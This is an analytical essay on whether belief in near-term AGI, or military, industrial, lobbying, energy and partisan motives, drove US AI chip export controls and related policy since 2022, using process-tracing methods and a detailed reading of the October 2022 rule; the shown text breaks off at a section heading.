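# Did Belief in Near-Term AGI Drive US AI Security Policy, or Did Other Motives?

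## The policies in dispute and the explanations offered for them

Since 2022 the United States government has treated artificial intelligence as a matter of national security. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, subsidized domestic chip factories, sped up permitting for data centers and power plants, rescinded its own AI rules and challenged those of the states, and bought AI for its armed forces. Two administrations of opposite parties pursued these policies, and the second reversed much of what the first had done. Observers disagree about why. Some say that officials expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at nearly all mental work, within a few years and wanted the United States to have it before China. Others point to military rivalry, domestic manufacturing, lobbying, energy and party politics, motives that long predate talk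 of AGI in Washington.

Motives are hard to infer from a policy that people with very different beliefs can support. An official who expects AGI in three years has reason to deny China advanced chips, since a country without them will probably get there second, but an official who has never heard of AGI can want the same thing because the chips also help to model nuclear weapons and break codes. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI and worked on the chip controls from 2021, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". That doesn't establish what he and his colleagues were thinking at the time, since a policy can be defensible without a belief in near-term AGI and still have been adopted because of it.

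### AGI, and two beliefs about it

AGI has no agreed definition. Here it means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. Journalists often use a slightly more demanding definition. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person, while New York Times Opinion's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* describes one that beats humans at almost any cognitive task. Read literally, the first definition includes physical work such as plumbing and the second does not, so a predicted date for AGI depends on which one is used.

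Superintelligence is a further step, which Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. Since September 2026 the phrase has also been the federal government's term for AI in general, because President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The legal definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *Definitions*, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. So the "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" in a November 2026 chip rule, quoted in Johnson's (2026) *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, are ordinary AI chips.

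The AGI-imminence belief is the belief that AGI, or something close to it, will probably arrive within about five years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, clearly holds it, since according to TIME he expects the first AGI during Trump's second term. It is less clear whether Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held it. He told the magazine that in 2022 he started a classified planning exercise across several departments for the possibility of AGI's arrival. The exercise shows that Sullivan took AGI seriously, but not that he expected it by 2027, because governments plan for many things they think unlikely.

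The compute-scaling belief is weaker. It holds that more computing power keeps producing more capable AI, and it attaches no date to AGI. Its main support is the so-called scaling laws, which researchers including Dario Amodei, later a founder of the AI company Anthropic, set out in 2020. In simplified form the relation is a power law:

L(C) ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used to train it, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their experiments, with α a small positive number. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−α). This regularity persuaded Buchanan, who told ChinaTalk that his conviction about computing power dates from 2018 to 2020, when the scaling laws took shape, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 model of 2020 strengthened it.

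Predicting AGI within five years from the formula requires adding a forecast of how fast computing power will grow and a guess about how low the error must fall before a model can do, for example, a lawyer's job. The formula contains no date or threshold, and it doesn't establish that a low error would be enough. People often skip these steps. Segal, for instance, moves in two sentences from the continuation of scaling laws to superintelligence in three to five years, though he is reporting a view common among leaders of AI companies and writes only that it "could" follow.

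A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, shows how the same confusion can affect the history. *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) suggests that the Biden administration may have had a race to superintelligence in mind when it tightened chip controls in 2022. Its evidence is an account by Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, who wrote that "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. That conclusion is the compute-scaling belief, and Miller's remark, as quoted there, includes no reference to AGI and no date. The two beliefs are easy to confuse partly because they lead to the same policy of keeping the chips away from a rival, and partly because many of the same people hold both.

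### Chips, training compute and export controls

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, is the best-known supplier. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that, so developers run many thousands of chips side by side for weeks or months. Officials came to see the chips as a point of leverage because training requires so many of them, and scarce hardware in that quantity is harder to move across borders than code or ideas.

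Export controls are rules that require a government license to send listed goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS can refuse a license, grant it, or grant it with conditions, so a control is not always a ban. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the controls can also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This matters for chips because the most advanced ones are made in Taiwan.

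### The policies

The dispute concerns eight policies or groups of policies. Some took several years and several documents, and for those the date given is for the best-known step.

- August 2022: President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States.
- October 2022: BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them.
- 2024: The Pentagon's yearly request for AI money reached $1.8 billion, up from roughly $800 million in 2021, by the count in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.
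- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the diffusion rule, which set worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips and for some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
- July 2025: Trump signed an order to speed up the building of data centers, one of three AI orders that month described in HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*.
- December 2025: Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.
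- December 2025: Trump signed an order against state AI laws, having already revoked Biden's federal AI policy.
- September 2026: Trump signed the renaming order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### The explanations

The claim that belief in imminent AGI drove policy is mostly about the Biden export controls. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, writes that fear of AGI's arrival partly drove the attempt to contain China, and that key officials grew more worried about it after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Brookings traces the 2023 chip rules and the diffusion rule to the same thinking. The idea had advocates close to policymakers. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was reportedly influential in policy circles, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The same paper notes that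 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. However, the presence of such advocates is weak evidence that the idea caused the policy, and both the essay and the commission's call came after the first chip controls.

Buchanan himself gives the conventional military account. He told ChinaTalk that when officials justified the controls, they talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before they got to very powerful AI. The longer history also fits this account. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Washington began with restrictions on particular Chinese firms and widened them into controls on the whole field as it increasingly saw China as its main strategic competitor. But Buchanan was an architect of the policy, so he has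 reason to prefer a justification that will hold up even if AGI never comes.

He attributes the CHIPS Act to semiconductor industrial policy, the wish to have a strong chip industry for its own sake. He calls the act a supply-chain policy and "not an AGI-focused policy at all", and credits others with it. Under Trump, the industrial argument became a reason to sell chips abroad. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, described this view in The Ringer's *American democracy as we know it might not survive this technology* (2026). He said the administration's people see the matter from Silicon Valley's perspective and want to build global ecosystems around American chips.

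Transformer also argues that lobbying shaped policy, and this half of its article is better documented. Companies have cited the race with China when asking for military contracts, looser rules and faster construction. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, described the method to the magazine: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AGI has also served as a sales argument. The New Yorker reports that in 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money; one official concluded that it was a pitch. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), goes further, arguing that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. He co-authored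 the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think-tank work that it credits with shaping Biden's policy.

"Lobbying" is too broad an explanation to predict much, because the companies want opposite things. Nvidia has called export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants them tighter. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, later spoke for Anthropic in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said the company emphasizes the controls because it expects hardware to be America's advantage for several years. His beliefs are hard to separate from commercial interest, since he has argued for the policy both in government and at Anthropic.

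The energy explanation is drawn from the content of the measures rather than from a well-known group of critics. A government that already wants more power plants and lighter permitting can conveniently use AI to justify them. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, his main strategy document on AI, combined investment in energy infrastructure with deregulation, as TIME notes. Anthropic also wants power and permitting barriers removed, so an order that speeds up construction could come from an energy agenda, a lab's lobbying, or a desire to reach AGI quickly.

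Trump's own words support partisan deregulation as a motive. In The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order on state laws, he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor’s attempt to paralyze this industry". A later fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies overreaching and harmful. TIME describes the people who staffed Trump's technology offices as libertarian investors who had long resented those policies and suspected that talk of catastrophic AI risk was a cover for censorship.

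Trade bargaining and electoral pressure also appear as motives in some of the cases. On trade, Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reports November 2026 remarks in which Trump described a cabinet quarrel over chip enforcement between a secretary who wanted to be friendly with China and another who wanted a "blow-up". On electoral pressure, Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

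### Why the motive matters

A policy based on the belief that AGI is near should change when that belief changes. The case for a costly chip blockade weakens if AGI looks further off and strengthens if it looks closer. Neither change is a reason to alter a policy meant to keep China from using American chips to model warheads.

People who advise governments still disagree about this. In Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of their January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that strategy depends on three questions: whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is truly racing. Two possible answers to each give eight possible worlds. In the world where superintelligence is achievable, hard to copy and China is racing, they want controls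 tightened along the whole chip supply chain. A month later, a Brookings commentary took up the first question and concluded that Trump was right to loosen the controls because progress had leveled off. Later models have made that premise out of date. The argument also works only if the expectation of superintelligence was what justified the controls. If Buchanan is right that the controls made sense without that expectation, a plateau would have been no reason to relax them, and the commentary would have to rely on its other arguments, about lost sales and Chinese substitutes.

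Disbelief in near-term AGI can also drive policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer argues that without AGI as a finish line, cutting off China's chip supply loses much of its purpose, and winning comes to mean that the world runs on American technology. A change in beliefs about AGI could therefore help explain why the second administration undid what the first had built, even if nobody in the second believed in AGI.

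### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether officials believed AGI was near, whether they cited that belief, and whether it changed what they did.

Buchanan's account shows that an official's beliefs can differ from the justification he gives for a policy. After leaving office he told the columnist Ezra Klein, as excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after its time. In the same conversation, Klein mentioned a timeline of two or three years. This is fair evidence that a senior official took near-term AGI seriously by the end of the Biden term, but weaker evidence about 2022. Yet the justification he remembers giving for the chip controls began with weapons and codes. In the reverse case, the renaming order uses "Super Intelligence"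 on every page without committing anyone to a forecast. The AI Action Plan does not mention AGI, which is consistent with what Ball told TIME, that most people in the administration thought a runaway intelligence explosion unlikely.

The third question is the hardest, because an official can hold a belief, repeat it in public and still act just as they would have without it. If several motives were each enough to produce a policy, which social scientists call overdetermination, the policy would have been the same without the belief. The belief can also affect policy indirectly. TIME observes that the Trump administration, despite its doubts about AGI, gave the leading AI companies much of what they most wanted, and those companies are convinced that AGI is near. If that conviction led them to lobby harder, belief in AGI shaped the policy even though the officials who signed it did not share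 the belief.

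## What evidence could show that belief in near-term AGI mattered

US officials made each of the disputed decisions only once, so researchers can't observe what they would have decided in October 2022 if they had never heard of AGI. Political scientists who face this problem use process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a single decision against the record of who proposed what, in which meeting, how early and for what reasons.

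The method is harder to apply to ideas than to interests. Jacobs (2013) argues in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas* that anyone who claims an idea shaped a policy has to show that officials held the idea, applied it to the choice in question, and were not just reflecting their material circumstances. Ideas and interests also tend to favor the same choices. Members of Congress who vote conservatively on social issues usually hold conservative views and come from conservative districts, so either fact could explain their votes. Similarly, a president who wants to be tough on China will probably appoint advisers who think chips are decisive, and those advisers would then support the same rule whether they followed their own convictions or the president's wishes.

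Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane, who edited a book on ideas in foreign policy, complained that analysts tend to assume ideas affect policy without demonstrating it. Yee (1996) cites their complaint in *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*. One study he reviews found that in 66% of cases American policy changed in line with public opinion within about a year, and concluded that opinion was an important cause of policy. Yee objects that a correlation can't establish this, since something else may have caused the policy change. The same objection applies here, because talk of AGI in Washington, controls on chips and military tension with China all grew over the same few years.

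### Four tests

Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four tests in 1997, and Andrew Bennett and others later refined them. The tests differ in whether failing one rules out an explanation and whether passing one is enough to establish it.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible without confirming it or ruling it out. Sullivan's classified planning exercise of 2022 is an example, since it fits an expectation of near-term AGI only slightly better than it fits ordinary contingency planning.

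An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does little to confirm it. The claim that ChatGPT frightened officials into the October 2022 chip controls fails such a test, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. The claim that the scaling laws of 2020 persuaded them passes the test, so it remains possible but unproven.

Smoking-gun evidence would come close to proving that belief in near-term AGI mattered. An example would be a memo from before the decision that proposed a particular limit on chip performance because its author expected AGI by 2027, if the officials in charge adopted the limit for that reason. Rival explanations could hardly account for such a memo. Failing to find one would mean little, though, because the officials may have talked instead of writing, or the file may still be secret.

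Doubly decisive tests, which support one explanation and eliminate the others, are rare. Reliable minutes of a meeting on the diffusion rule could record each participant's position, and good earlier evidence could show what each expected from AI. If those who expected AGI soon supported the rule and the others opposed it, regardless of department, this would support the belief explanation and count heavily against departmental interest. Jacobs thinks such comparisons are nearly doubly decisive when the researcher can measure positions, beliefs and interests well.

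The labels depend on background knowledge. If governments almost never held planning exercises for events they thought unlikely, Sullivan's exercise would be much stronger evidence than the label "straw in the wind" implies.

### An illustrative calculation

The tests are rough versions of a rule in probability called Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

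The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false. The numbers that follow are invented to show the method.

Start with odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% probability, that the AGI-imminence belief made a difference to some rule. A former official then says in an interview that AGI was on everyone's mind. If the chance of hearing this is 60% when the belief mattered and 40% when it didn't, the ratio is 1.5:

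1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2, or a probability of 33%

Now set the interview aside and suppose that a researcher finds an internal memo of the time that argues for the rule from an AGI forecast. The chance of finding one is 30% if the belief mattered and 3% if it didn't, a ratio of 10:

1/3 × 10 = 10/3, or a probability of 77%

The memo is stronger evidence because, although it was unlikely to turn up in either case, it would be much less likely to turn up if the belief had made no difference.

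The two ratios can be multiplied only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the belief mattered. They are not independent if the same official wrote the memo and gave the interview, because someone who made the AGI argument in a memo will probably repeat it years later, whether or not it influenced the decision. In that case, the ratio for the memo should be multiplied by the ratio for the interview *given the memo*, which is close to 1. The probability therefore stays at about 77%, instead of rising to the 83% (odds of 5 to 1) that multiplying the original ratios would give.

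Writers in this debate often share sources. For example, Brookings relies on Chris Miller's account for what it suggests about the 2022 controls, so a historian who cites both as independent evidence counts Miller's account twice.

The same calculation applies to a failure to find the memo, and the result depends on how complete the archive is. With a complete archive, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.97, and the probability falls from 25% to about 19%. If only one such memo in ten ever becomes public, the probability stays just under 25%. National security files usually remain closed for decades, so recent chip policy is closer to the second case.

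### What officials wrote and said

Records of private deliberation are usually the best evidence of what officials thought, because people trying to solve a problem together have less reason to say things for effect. Jacobs points to Yuen Foong Khong's study of the Vietnam War, in which minutes and letters show American officials reasoning repeatedly from the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and from the Korean War. Khong also predicted that they would discount information that didn't fit these analogies. An official who brought up Munich only to win an argument would have no reason to discount such information. Equivalent evidence for AGI would be files on visas, power supply and laboratory security in which an official kept returning to short timelines despite having nothing to gain by raising them.

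Private records can also mislead, because officials try to persuade one another in private too, and they choose which papers to keep and release. If everyone in a meeting shares a belief, they may never mention it.

What officials leave unsaid can be evidence of their thinking when the record of their discussions is good. When German officials designed the first public pension scheme in 1889, they never discussed the danger that a later government would raid its fund, and political misappropriation emptied it within 30 years. Jacobs treats their silence as evidence of how they thought about pensions. The transcripts are fairly complete and cover several settings, and some participants would have helped their own case by raising the danger. Historians don't yet have a comparable record of the AI decisions.

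Public justifications are easier to find and less reliable. Politicians have an incentive to hide self-interested motives and give reasons that most people accept, which biases the evidence toward respectable ideas. Belief in near-term AGI could be underreported, however, because for much of this period forecasts of human-level machines sounded eccentric, while warnings about nuclear weapons did not. Lawyers also prefer to base export rules on established grounds such as weapons proliferation and military use, which are easier to defend than a forecast. A rule would therefore probably not mention AGI whether or not its drafters had it in mind. Terminology can also overstate concern about AGI, as it does in federal documents since September 2026, which use "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

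Hindsight distorts retrospective interviews, and Jacobs warns that interviewees have much the same incentives as people giving speeches. An official interviewed while models are improving quickly may remember more foresight than he had. One who wants his policy to survive a skeptical successor may remember mainly the concerns about weapons. Recollections such as Buchanan's and Sullivan's are most useful when they go against the speaker's present interest or contain checkable details.

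### Timing

To judge from timing whether belief in near-term AGI shaped a rule, the relevant date is when officials settled the rule's main features, which may be long before they published it. Brookings relies on timing when it traces the 2023 chip rules and the diffusion rule to the talk of superintelligence that followed ChatGPT. The events did happen in that order, but if a draft of the 2023 rules existed before ChatGPT, its release can explain at most the later changes. The same limit applies to a forecast or famous essay that appeared during drafting.

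Jacobs recommends finding the stage at which an option disappeared, then studying the people involved up to that point. His example is British pensions in the 1920s. Ministers first proposed a scheme with a large reserve fund, which was unattractive to voters because it cost more in the short run. A committee of civil servants rejected it because they thought politicians would be unable to resist spending the reserve, and the record contains no further discussion of the idea. Electoral calculation explains this badly, since the ministers, who had to face voters, proposed the unpopular scheme and civil servants removed it. For the chip controls, a historian would want to know when officials gave up on restricting only particular Chinese firms, and what the people involved in that decision expected from AI.

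The order of events can still mislead if officials anticipate their superiors' decisions. Civil servants may drop an option because they know the minister would refuse it, and then the minister's motives matter even though he never saw the proposal.

### Design and money

A policy's details are harder to fake than its stated purpose. Jacobs asks whether a measure is designed as someone with the supposed motive would have designed it. President George W. Bush's administration presented the 2001 tax cuts partly as a quick stimulus, but most of the money came late and went to wealthy people, who were the least likely to spend it. Features that require a sacrifice are the strongest evidence of motive. Alastair Iain Johnston found that China in the 1980s and 1990s mostly accepted arms-control agreements that required little sacrifice from its military and avoided those that would have constrained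 it. He concluded that a new belief in cooperation did not explain China's participation, although Chinese officials had spent years meeting Western experts who held that belief.

In AI policy, the revealing details are technical, such as which chips a performance threshold catches, whether a rule covers cloud services that rent computing power to foreign companies, and whether it protects model weights. The main difficulty is that the compute-scaling belief can lead officials to choose all of these provisions without expecting AGI by any particular date. Compromise is another difficulty, because a loophole may mean that officials didn't take AGI seriously or that the Commerce Department had to satisfy chipmakers and allies. Jacobs suggests checking whether the departures from a measure's original logic match the demands of someone who had the power to block it.

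Budgets are a useful check on rhetoric because money spent on one program is unavailable for another, but a small AI budget is weak evidence that officials doubted near-term AGI. In the Foreign Affairs essay that Kritik Bakış reposted, Sullivan and Feldman note that the government doesn't own the leading AI labs and influences them through export controls, permits, immigration rules and the expectations it creates. They call many of these policies an implicit subsidy. A president convinced that AGI was two years away could do a great deal with such policies while asking Congress for little money. A large AI budget can also mislead, because agencies have reason to relabel existing work as AI when AI is in fashion. And because budgets are set yearly, a request may reflect the thinking of a year or two earlier.

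### Differences between officials and administrations

Comparing people within a single government can separate motives that coincide in the government as a whole. Bennett did this for Soviet and Russian military interventions. The armed forces had an institutional interest in a larger role, but officers who had fought in the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest uniformed opponents of the later war in Chechnya. Their personal experience explains that pattern better than the army's institutional interest does. In AI policy, the useful comparison is between officials in similar jobs who had different expectations about AGI, though their public positions may differ from their real ones.

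People also bring ideas into government. Margaret Weir showed that the American government took up Keynesian economics early because so many of its officials are political appointees who come and go, while in Britain a closed Treasury kept the Keynesians out until the Second World War. Jacobs considers this kind of evidence strongest when the newcomers had stated their views earlier, in a setting where they had little to gain. What Buchanan wrote about computing power between 2018 and 2020, before he joined the White House, is therefore better evidence than his recollections now. Still, a president may pick experts to justify something he already wants to do.

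Differences between administrations are harder to use as evidence. The administration that took office in January 2025 had different views on AGI, but also a different party, donors and trade policy, and any of these could explain why chip policy changed. Continuity under pressure to change can be better evidence that a belief mattered. Goldstein found that the United States kept lowering tariffs after 1945 even as its trade position deteriorated and organized industries lobbied for protection, which suggests that belief in free trade influenced policy. For AGI, the equivalent would be officials who kept a policy after it had become much more damaging commercially or diplomatically.

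A historian who looked only at the chip controls, where belief in near-term AGI had the best chance of making a difference, would probably overstate its influence on AI policy in general.

### Why the direction of a policy proves little

A person's support for chip controls is weak evidence of what they expect from AI, as Sullivan and Feldman's eight possible worlds show. The table lists the four worlds in which China is racing for the most advanced AI, and what Sullivan and Feldman say about export controls in each.

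| World | Superintelligence achievable? | Catching up | Role of export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Tighten them "to the limits of enforceability" |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Nearly useless if China has its own alternative to American computing hardware; otherwise a way to buy time |
| Five | No | Hard | Still valuable for slowing China, with care not to hinder the spread of American systems abroad |
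| Seven | No | Easy | Less benefit, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |

Controls make sense in World Five, even though it has no superintelligence, and may be pointless in World Three, where superintelligence exists. Whether China can catch up easily therefore matters at least as much as how far AI will advance. An official may support controls because they think chips are hard to copy, without expecting superintelligence.

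The choices that depend on expecting superintelligence are more extreme. In World One, the United States might consider a second Manhattan Project, with wartime secrecy and perhaps new legal powers over industry. It would protect data centers and model weights against theft and sabotage, and might seek an agreement with Beijing to slow development while both sides worked on safety. In World Five, research spending stays below emergency levels, industrial policy is long-term, and the main risk is misuse of AI rather than loss of control over it. If belief in near-term AGI drove policy, historians should find World One measures, or at least a serious internal debate about them.

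The essay has two limits as a guide to motives. It is about whether superintelligence is achievable, not whether AGI will arrive within five years. It also advises officials to guard against the most dangerous scenarios even when they consider them unlikely. An official who gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance could follow that advice and tighten controls. The possibility of AGI would then have influenced the policy even if nobody held the AGI-imminence belief, which requires thinking that AGI will *probably* arrive.

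### What the belief predicts

Evidence supports the view that belief in near-term AGI drove US AI security policy only if we would not also expect to see that evidence under the rival explanations. Four features of a policy are the most useful for distinguishing between these explanations.

- **Quick results.** If superintelligence is close, as Brookings reconstructs the argument, delaying China by just a few years could give the United States a permanent lead. Officials who think this should accept a control that works for three years and pushes China to build its own chip industry over ten. Officials preparing for a rivalry of several decades should worry much more about the ten years.
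- **Attention to training compute and model weights.** Someone who expects AGI cares most about large clusters of the best chips and about the theft of finished models. Industrial policy is also concerned with the ordinary chips in cars and appliances, and the conventional military case extends to hardware that never trains a large model.
- **Acceptance of large commercial losses.** A few years of lost sales are a small price for a decisive lead, so exemptions for important customers should be rare. Lobbying and trade bargaining predict many exemptions.
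- **Revision when forecasts move.** Controls should follow the expected date of AGI, even if China's military and the chip market haven't changed.

Each of these four features can occur without belief in near-term AGI. Elected politicians like quick results for their own reasons, military planners have often accepted lost trade, and the compute-scaling belief explains the attention to training compute. But a policy with all four features would be hard to explain without belief in near-term AGI.

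The last feature is the most distinctive, because only a motive that depends on when AGI will arrive should respond to a change in the expected date, but it is difficult to test. Jacobs points out that theories in which people learn from events rarely specify how much has to happen before people change their minds. British policymakers kept following Keynesian economics through years of poor results in the 1970s, and gave it up only after repeated failures that the theory couldn't explain. Believers in near-term AGI can similarly respond to a disappointing year by pushing their forecast back a year and keeping the same policy. A slow policy response is therefore only weak evidence that the belief didn't matter. Stronger evidence that it did would be policy that changed promptly both when forecasts moved earlier and when they moved later.

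### Overdetermination and the counterfactual test

The usual test of whether a factor mattered is counterfactual, asking whether the policy would still have happened without that factor if everything else had stayed the same. This test fails when a policy is overdetermined. If fear of Chinese weapons research and the expectation of AGI were each enough to produce the 2022 chip controls, the controls would have happened with only one of them. Neither motive would then appear to have mattered, even though together they account for the whole policy.

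Yee, citing Margaret Marini and Burton Singer, writes that several combinations of causes can each be sufficient for an outcome. A single factor can belong to more than one of these combinations, so trying to isolate its separate effect may be a mistake. This is a reason to distrust statements that belief in near-term AGI accounts for, say, 30% of a policy. The percentages in the calculation above instead express how confident one should be that the belief changed anything at all.

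Those who think the belief mattered have a good reply to the problem of overdetermination. Even if the US would have adopted some chip controls without the belief, the rule might have come two years later, covered fewer countries or left out model weights. Yee recommends separating what officials prefer from what they choose, enact and implement, and a belief could affect one of these stages but not the others. Miller's account, as Brookings quotes it, is that concern over scaling laws led the administration to "ratchet upward" the chip controls. This describes a change in how far an existing policy went, though the belief involved was about compute scaling.

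The reply can also make the question too easy, because if any change in a rule counts, almost every belief held by anyone involved will have mattered. A belief that brought a rule forward by a month, or altered a paragraph of its preamble, would pass the counterfactual test without being the reason for the policy. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which features are important, such as the year of adoption, the countries covered, the performance threshold and the treatment of model weights, and asking about those.

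## The October 2022 chip controls and military competition with China

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's access to the most capable AI chips and the equipment for making them. This was almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in Washington talked about AGI. If belief in near-term AGI shaped the rule, it probably did so through a small group of officials. Several of them have since described their thinking, and some had published their views before entering government.

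### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added a new entry, numbered 3A090, to the list of controlled goods. A chip falls under this entry if it meets two conditions at once. It must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it must score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance:

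score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip reaches a score of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The rule blocked Nvidia's A100, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China in the AI race* (2023). The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS therefore set both limits just low enough to cover the chip that AI developers most wanted at the time.

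These limits fit AI training better than they fit weapons design. Training runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so it depends on fast links between them, and low-precision numbers are usually good enough. Simulating a nuclear explosion typically requires 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors accumulate over a long calculation. The rule's separate limit on supercomputers uses the more precise formats.

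| Item | Limit in the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Links of 600 gigabytes a second or more, and a performance score of 4,800 or more |
| Supercomputers | 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Factories for logic chips | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers, or below |
| Factories for DRAM (working memory) | 18 nanometers half-pitch or less |
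| Factories for NAND flash (storage) | 128 layers or more |

The limit on flash memory is the hardest to connect with AGI. Flash stores data in phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and it was never the main bottleneck in training large models. A wish to hold back China's chip industry in general, or its military electronics, explains the limit better.

The controls on advanced chips applied to every buyer in China and every use. BIS said it would deny license applications by default, and it extended the license requirement to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS expected the chip provisions to generate about 1,600 additional license applications a year. The rule also tightened existing restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations, including seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

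BIS didn't restrict exports of trained models, and Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips in data centers outside China. Someone afraid that China would reach AGI first would have wanted to close both gaps, since a company can train a model on rented chips or steal one that a competitor has trained. These gaps are only weak evidence against the AGI explanation, because in 2022 there were few models worth stealing and BIS was already attempting something new.

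### The grounds that BIS gave

BIS justified the rule by citing weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve radar and electronic warfare, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. AI features heavily in this account as a tool for soldiers and police. BIS noted China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and said it intended to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to American interests. In its justification, BIS did not mention AGI or forecast what AI would be able to do.

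The law partly explains the emphasis on weapons. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the government to control Americans' work on nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. BIS relied on the act for the part of the October rule that required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS argued that such chips could help model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which factories served military purposes. Drafters who privately worried about AGI would have had to give much the same justification under the act.

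BIS also skipped the usual public comment period, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Officials would have had reason to hurry if they expected AGI soon, but also if they only feared that Chinese buyers would stockpile chips and equipment during that period.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), is more direct about AI. In it, Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said his "north star" was keeping technology with military applications from China's armed forces and intelligence services. But the background section mentions restrictions that BIS had placed on particular companies in recent months, and describes the chips concerned as essential for "highly capable artificial intelligence applications". According to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to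 the Future of AI*, those restrictions became public on September 1 and stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. BIS had therefore chosen AI chips as a target by the end of that summer, and AI was an explicit concern before ChatGPT, though the quoted phrase could describe a facial recognition system as well as a step toward AGI.

### Military precedents

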